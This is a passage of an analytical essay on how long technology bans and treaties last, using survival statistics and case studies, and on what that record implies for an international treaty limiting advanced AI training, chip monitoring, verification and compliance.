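Kelly's own explanation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that bans only postpone the use of a technology, because a ban that lasts until the technology is obsolete has prevented its use for as long as people wanted it. He is more convincing when he points out that a technology banned in one country usually thrives in another. That is a good reason to doubt national bans, but it applies less to a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, which almost every state has joined.

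### Counting bans that have not ended

Kelly's chart includes only bans that are over, which makes bans look shorter than they are. Suppose five bans ended after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 years, and five others are still in force after 30, 50, 60, 70 and 100 years. The bans that ended lasted 30 years on average, while those still in force have already lasted 62 years on average and could last longer.

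One way to use all ten is to assume that every ban has the same chance of ending in any year. Together the ten bans have been in force for 460 years, and five of them ended in that time. That is one ending for every 92 years, so the estimated average length is

(150 + 310) / 5 = 92 years.

The assumption may be wrong, because bans might become more fragile as the technology improves, or more secure as people get used to them. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, does not need the assumption. Each time a ban ends, the method calculates what share of the bans still under observation lasted beyond that point, then multiplies these shares together. In this example, 90 per cent of bans last beyond year 10, 80 per cent beyond year 20 and 70 per cent beyond year 30. One continuing ban is only 30 years old, so six are left to observe at year 40.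 One of the six ends that year, which reduces the share to 58 per cent. One of the remaining five ends at year 50, which reduces it to 47 per cent. By this method a typical ban lasts about 50 years, compared with 30 for those that have ended.

Real treaties show the same gap. The Washington Naval Treaty ended about 15 years after signature, the ABM Treaty about 30 and New START about 16, an average of 20. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force after about 58 years, the Biological Weapons Convention after about 55, the Montreal Protocol after about 39 and the Chemical Weapons Convention after about 34. Dividing the total years for all seven by the three endings, the method used for the ten invented bans, gives an average of 82 years. Adding the INF Treaty, which ended after 32 years, lowers it to 70. With so few cases, the average depends heavily on which treaties are included.

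Leaving out continuing bans can also make bans seem to be getting shorter when they are not. A ban that began twenty years ago can appear on a chart like Kelly's only if it lasted less than twenty years. If every ban in history had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the average ban would last 100 years. But among bans that are already over, those that began 500 years ago would have lasted 97 years on average, those that began 100 years ago 42 years, and those that began 20 years ago only 10. Kelly may be right that modern bans are shorter, but his chart would slope downwards even if the length of bans had not changed.

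Legal scholars already use methods that can measure how long agreements last even when some are still in force. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko applied one to international agreements made by the United States. Those that went through the Senate as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, which a president can make without that procedure. Nyarko takes this as evidence that treaties signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes that longer duration shows stronger commitment. The Biological Weapons Convention also fits this view, since it has lasted despite Soviet cheating.

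### Technologies that nobody built

Kelly's survey also leaves out restraint that required no ban. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists many examples. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. In England, people avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

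But many abandoned projects were useless, or cost more than they were worth. Ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city, so Teller's seems to have had little military use. Maas also lists Project Excalibur, an American plan to shoot down missiles with lasers powered by nuclear explosions, among the projects that the United States dropped over risks and treaty commitments, but its scientists never showed that it would work. Another of his examples, Project Westford, put copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, which communications satellites soon did better.

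Maas accepts that some projects were not worth pursuing but objects to assuming this about all of them, because people who know that a technology was never built can easily persuade themselves that it never could have been built. His warning is fair, but it doesn't establish how many of his cases were real sacrifices. To find out, we would need to know what each project's backers expected to gain and why they stopped.

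### Three technologies resisted despite large gains

AI Impacts' project on "resisted technological temptations" covers only valuable technologies that someone gave up because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated and about a dozen it has not, including airships, fracking and genetically modified crops.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
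|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards avoided approving risky research |

Geoengineering here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Until 2006 scientists avoided publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than fifty appeared a year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked, and researchers tried and failed twice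 between 2010 and early 2023 to arrange one. Opponents objected partly because nobody had shown the method to be safe, which is difficult to do without experiments.

A second part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares countries that made different choices about nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided after Fukushima to close its plants. Economists estimated that shutting half of them added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. They valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion a year.

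The United States never banned nuclear power, but its safety rules became stricter and often changed while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. CNAS (2025) cites an analysis linking the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident cannot have started the decline in the United States, because every reactor that American companies had finished by 2023 was begun by 1978, apart from two begun in 2013.

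In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first challenge trial of a Covid-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. Korzekwa's explanation is that an ethics board gets blamed if it approves a trial and a volunteer dies, but hardly at all if people die because a vaccine came late.

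The estimates of value are very rough. Korzekwa says faster vaccines could have saved "many thousands" of lives, while the group's table lists at least 100,000. It is also unclear who could have collected the money. Most of the trillions from geoengineering would be spread across the world, and a single large country would gain about $10 billion a year. A vaccine maker might have earned little more by selling its doses a month or two earlier. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

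The definition also fits nuclear power only loosely. Italians and Germans who voted against reactors feared accidents in their own countries, so they could have been harmed themselves. The challenge trials fit better because the risk was to the volunteers, although the boards were also protecting themselves from blame.

AI Impacts looked for promising examples of resistance, so its collection can't show how often people resist. It does show that governments and professions have sometimes given up something very valuable for decades. Most such cases would not appear on Kelly's list, which covers official bans. Of the three cases, only the nuclear bans in countries like Italy would qualify.

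### Whether treaties have the effects they promise

The largest statistical study of treaties, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, measures their effects rather than how long they last. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies that measured what a treaty had done. Co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, for its article *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. They covered 53 treaties.

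*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some treaties were associated with harm. For example, studies recorded more child labour and worse human rights practices after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

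Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by a few countries did better than those negotiated by many.

The evidence on enforcement is thinner than it sounds. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers of treaties:

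| Subject | Treaties studied | With an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

The trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. For all other subjects, the finding is based on comparing two environmental treaties that had an enforcement mechanism with 31 treaties that did not. None of the security treaties had one, so the study cannot show whether sanctions would have made an arms treaty work better.

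It also left out treaties between two countries, including most of the Cold War agreements that relied on inspections. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, focused on health and did not list arms control among the subjects to compare. The result on oversight is therefore weak evidence against inspections like those under the INF Treaty.

Another difficulty is that the team combined studies of things as different as tariffs and torture by converting each result to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty raised trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, which gives a Z-statistic of 4. Another finds that a treaty reduced torture by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15, which gives a Z-statistic of about 1.3. The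 second treaty may have had a much larger effect, but the first counts as the stronger result. Governments record trade in great detail and hide torture, so trade treaties may appear more effective partly because the data on them are better.

As in studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a useless treaty can look effective if most of the countries that join were already willing to comply. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this bias exists but argues that a treaty can both attract willing countries and change how they behave. The bias can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them. Nearly every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so researchers have few non-members to compare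 with members.

The team found larger effects when researchers measured them soon after signature than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations may do more than the legal obligations that follow to persuade governments to change. But governments may also sign a treaty when they are already changing course, in which case the improvement would appear around the signature without the treaty having caused it.

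These objections mean that the effect of treaties is unknown for most subjects, not that treaties work. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough. Later accounts have sometimes made the result sound more sweeping. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist, not the number studied.

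### What a better dataset would need

A reliable estimate of how long bans last would start from a list of attempts chosen without regard to their outcomes. Kreps provides one for arms control in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, covering every agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Including failed proposals matters because a database of finished agreements, like the one at Uppsala, cannot show how often governments try and fail to agree. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* instead limits its cases by place and time, comparing 22 agreements made since the end of the First World War. It examines which combinations of four conditions accompany success or failure, but like Scharre and Lamberth's study, it has few cases for so many combinations.

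Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a ban. In *An anatomy of digital technology bans*, Iglesias Keller and Appelman point out that so-called bans on digital technologies rarely prohibit them completely. Researchers could count Britain's rules on exporting machines as one ban or several, depending on whether they decide that the licences Parliament allowed after 1824 ended the original ban.

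Deciding when a ban ends can be just as hard. Members of the Antarctic Treaty, which has kept military bases and nuclear tests off the continent since 1961, keep revising the detailed rules they have made under it. *Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) maps more than sixty years of the members' decisions and shows that they retire outdated ones in bulk during periodic reviews. A dataset that counted each decision as a separate restriction would record many short-lived rules, even though the main restrictions never lapsed.

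A ban can remain in law even if most of the people it covers ignore it, so its dates don't measure compliance. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to ban children under 16 from the main social media platforms. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* reports a survey of Australian teenagers four months later, in which only about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. The teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did.

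Researchers could avoid this by recording compliance at regular intervals and setting a level below which a ban counts as no longer effective, but the records for older cases are often too poor. For the Ming ban on private sea trade, historians would have to guess the decade in which most merchants stopped obeying, and the answer would differ between Guangdong and Zhejiang.

An analysis of how long bans last should include those still in force, treating their length so far as a minimum, and should be repeated as those bans continue. For example, four months before New START expired, nobody could have known its final length, but it had already lasted more than fifteen years.

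## What the record implies for restraining advanced AI

Some features that weakened earlier bans are especially strong in advanced AI. It has enormous civilian value, and people can easily copy and carry the knowledge behind it. In other ways AI looks easier to restrict, because developers need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and they keep most of them in large data centres.

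### AI and the earlier cases

| Condition | Advanced AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from evasion | Large profits and possibly military superiority | Harder than poison gas, which armies could do without |
| Enforcers' interests | The governments that would enforce a limit also want the technology | Like the Ming officials who profited from smuggling |
| Detection | Large data centres are conspicuous, but small clusters and research are not | Between battleships and germ weapons |
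| Number of suppliers | A handful for the most advanced chips | Easier than textile machines |
| Penalties | No outside body can punish the United States or China | Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Exits | A country that leaves could soon resume training with the chips it has | Harder than battleships, which took years to build |
| Demand | Companies, governments and the public already depend on AI | Harder than CFCs, which had substitutes |

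Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable to restraint on most of them. Leading in AI brings prestige rather than the disgrace attached to using gas, and almost any civilian advance in AI also has military uses. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgement, and Dasdan acknowledges that outsiders can observe large-scale computing to some extent.

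AI as a whole is widely integrated, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones. The same is true of drones and cyber weapons, on which states have reached almost no agreements. A limit on training very large models would cover a much narrower activity. With the methods used in 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore let a data centre run existing models but fit it with cables too slow for training.

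The supply of chips offers the most promising way to enforce restrictions on AI. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

A finished model is much easier to hide. Peter Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. A top open model takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who copies a model has the finished product, whereas Samuel Slater had to rebuild a spinning machine from memory.

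### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Its researchers think superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that might last for decades.

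The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Up to 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

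When the proposal appeared, developers were already training models with more computation than its upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Under the proposal, people could keep using those models but could not make large changes to them.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. A small hidden cluster could not easily break the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ 8-bit operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

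Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would need special permission to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. This would give those countries a reason to join, as the Montreal Protocol's trade rules did.

The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 such researchers, though tens of thousands of people may have relevant skills.

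Violators would first face measures such as sanctions. If those failed, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

The draft has a weakness also seen in the nuclear cases. A surprise inspection needs the consent of an executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either government could therefore block a surprise inspection of its own sites, or a formal finding that it had cheated. Each would still have its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but the only ways to punish the other would be sanctions or force.

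### What the precedents support

Scher and colleagues name precedents for each part of the treaty, but they acknowledge that a precedent shows a measure is feasible, not that it would work for AI.

| Part of the treaty | Precedents | What they support |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical caps | Washington Naval Treaty, 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests | Rivals can accept a number, even one below what they already have. Navies then competed in ships the treaty did not count. |
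| Declared sites | START I | Rivals can exchange locations and host hundreds of inspections. |
| Monitored production | INF Treaty | Inspectors can watch a factory gate for years. They did not have to work out what a chip was computing. |
| Monitored civilian use | International Atomic Energy Agency, with over 1,400 cameras | Many countries accept permanent monitoring of an industry. Nobody can copy uranium as they can software. |
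| Surprise inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention | States will accept the duty on paper. No member has ever used it. |
| Research limits | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made much nuclear research secret by default | A government can restrict its own scientists. |
| Use of force | Strikes on Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 | Some governments will attack a programme. In Iran, inspectors then lost track of the uranium. |

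The precedents are strongest for counting and monitoring large objects and weakest for restricting research. The closest precedent for limiting what scientists may develop is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years. A more encouraging example is a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. AI researchers who lost their jobs under a treaty might need similar help.

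### How escaped chips become more powerful

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, points out that any chips that a limit doesn't cover therefore become more useful every year, even if their number doesn't grow.

Suppose a treaty stops all large-scale training but a share s of the world's compute escapes it. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the escaped chips can do what the original total could do after

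ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

With 1 per cent outside the limit, efficiency has to improve a hundredfold:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | 10% escapes | 1% escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Carlsmith uses a 2024 study's estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is close to the middle row. The study's 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months gives 2.8 to 7.8 years when 1 per cent escapes. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

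One per cent is not an especially pessimistic assumption. Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling and of China's legal stock imply that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved roughly 2.5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute into China. A treaty that included China might recover many of those chips, but it would also give governments a new reason to hide some.

The same arithmetic applies to the draft treaty's thresholds, which are a factor of 100 apart. If efficiency triples every year, then after about four years a legal week of training on 16 H100s would produce a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations. To prevent this, the treaty would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, so inspectors would soon have to look for individual machines.

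These figures assume that one project controls all the escaped chips and has access to every new method. Progress would probably slow during a halt, since researchers would have less money and fewer chips for experiments, but it could speed up if AI systems did the research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect, which would make tracking human researchers less useful.

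Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models on fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for inspectors to find reliably. But some important methods show their value only at large scale, and tests of those would be easier to notice. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI reviews of companies' code, and sting operations. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level.

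If progress fell in proportion to research effort, cutting that effort to 10 per cent would slow efficiency gains to a tripling every ten years. A project with one per cent of the original compute would then need about 42 years to catch up, instead of four. The slowdown could be much smaller if the people who carried on in secret were unusually able. How long a limit on compute stays effective therefore depends heavily on a limit on research, which has the weakest precedents.

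Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could maintain a compute limit for at least a few years, but doubts that it could last for decades. The calculation supports this view if efficiency improves at roughly the 2024 rate. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, even a short halt would be difficult.

### Whether governments could act later

Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make restraint harder if governments wait for clearer evidence of danger. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Six more would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to unrecorded owners. The other four, such as a government's refusal to accept inspections, are mostly political and could change quickly.

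Once a developer had trained a dangerous model, even one it never released, governments would have to monitor every cluster that could run the model as well as the few that could train one. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett recommends some relatively cheap steps now, such as putting location trackers in new chips and encouraging small customers to rent chips instead of buying them. The British machine bans support the case for acting early, because they had little effect once capable workers had settled abroad. But Barnett says nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. His argument therefore justifies inexpensive steps that keep options open, but it doesn't show when a government should bear the expense of a full halt.

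### How a limit would end

Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The plan follows the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts. AI advances much faster, so Finke would impose limits from the start and defer only the conditions for relaxing them.

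If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A government that wanted the limit to lapse could therefore reject every condition and then refuse the extension. If efficiency were tripling every year, it would also take slightly less than five years for 1 per cent of the original compute to achieve what the full amount could at the start.

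Good conditions for relaxing a treaty's limit are hard to write. Finke considers requiring that testers be unable to trick a model into producing harmful output. In one test, people spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

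Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. Members could then respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. They found no precedent for such a strict rule, and a government leaving to build AI would have little reason to obey it.

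Even if the members agreed on safety standards, someone would have to apply them. Carlsmith notes that a national regulator can examine a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. An international body would employ people from rival countries, and the United States would probably expect anything it showed them to reach China. Approving a new model could therefore create the same transparency–security trade-off as inspecting a missile factory.

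Delay also does harm if safe AI would prevent deaths or other disasters. Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The first years of a halt might easily achieve that, but later ones might not.

### Would lasting restraint need a police state?

Matthew Barnett has argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Both worry that research would move to permissive countries and that better algorithms would eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer.

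Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that ordinary regulation can stop a technology. No American nuclear reactor started after 1978 was finished until 2023, because regulators kept tightening the rules until new plants cost too much. This happened without a war, an economic collapse or a police state, and the rest of the economy continued to grow. Innovation did not simply move abroad either, since countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970.

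Nuclear power is a favourable example for Heninger. Reactors are large and expensive, and they can't be copied the way software can. American companies also had other ways to generate electricity, so they had little to gain by evading the rules, while AI developers would have much more to gain.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Heninger writes that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about fifty years. Matthew Barnett has accepted that existing institutions might sustain a pause that long, but he thinks one of a thousand years would require something more drastic. Heninger answers that no institution lasts a thousand years unless each generation believes in it, and that this would be no easier for a police state.

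The remaining disagreement is about how fast algorithms would improve during a pause. For a compute limit to last fifty years with 1 per cent of compute outside it, algorithmic efficiency could improve by no more than about 10 per cent a year. Heninger expects progress to slow dramatically as money and talent move to other industries. If it does, ordinary rules on chips and data centres might be enough for a long time. If efficiency keeps tripling, governments would have to police ever smaller computers or give up the limit.

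Monitoring research would be more intrusive than monitoring chips. Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary", especially in another country. Scher and colleagues respond that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, the surveillance is still a reason for fear, because governments might use the treaty's powers for other purposes.

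### Would a pause store up a later jump?

Another objection is that a pause would only delay progress and then release it all at once. Chips and ideas would accumulate during the pause, and developers would use both as soon as it ended. Researchers call this buildup an overhang.

In a hypothetical five-year pause, the compute available for training doubles each year and the efficiency of its use triples each year. When the pause ends, developers have 32 times as much compute and can use it 243 times as efficiently, so the next models could have nearly 7,800 times as much effective compute as the last ones. If the treaty also freezes the stock of chips, and limits on research hold efficiency growth to 1.5 times a year, effective compute increases less than eightfold.

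Scher and colleagues' treaty would let its council limit chip production to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving. Such a limit would also make the jump smaller when restrictions end. Finke would raise the compute limit in steps, and Carlsmith prefers requiring new safety checks at each stage over a single pause. All three approaches would make a planned ending less abrupt.

They would help less if the treaty collapsed. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare for that day, as Britain's shipyards did. Without a pause, the same advances might have come sooner but more gradually, giving people more time to adapt to each one. Delay alone would not be enough, but a pause could still be worthwhile if researchers used it to make AI safer.

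### Whether rivals would comply

Any halt would have to include the main rivals. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

Dasdan argues that racing is plausibly each country's best choice whatever the others do. A country can win a decisive lead if the others hold back, and it has to keep up if they race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides cheat even though both would be better off complying.

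Carlsmith thinks AI may be a different kind of game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. He supposes that the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If a government values a future it leads at 100, a shared one at 80, one led by its rival at 60, and extinction at zero, then racing and winning is worth 50 on average whether or not the rival races. Waiting is worth 24 if the rival races and 72 if the rival also waits, so each side does best by copying the other.

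But a government that thinks AI is fairly safe would want to cheat even if it were sure that its rival was complying. If it sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction from racing and a 1 per cent chance if both sides wait, racing while its rival waits is worth 95 to it, and waiting is worth about 79. Dasdan's and Carlsmith's conclusions therefore depend largely on how dangerous leaders believe AI is, and a treaty would be safest if both governments believed the danger was high.

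The United States and China would also need to see what the other was doing. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Large data centres are about as easy to spot as battleships under construction, but secret research is harder to detect, more like the Soviet bioweapons programme.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international limit on advanced AI exists. The United States and China have held talks on AI, and Britain has proposed an international compact. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to suspend models, but an order by one government does not bind its rivals.

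Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical path to a treaty in stages. Countries would begin with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information, then set up secure channels and notify each other of large training runs. They would negotiate caps and test ways to verify them only in the third stage. Diplomacy in 2026 is mostly in the early stages, which require governments to give up very little.
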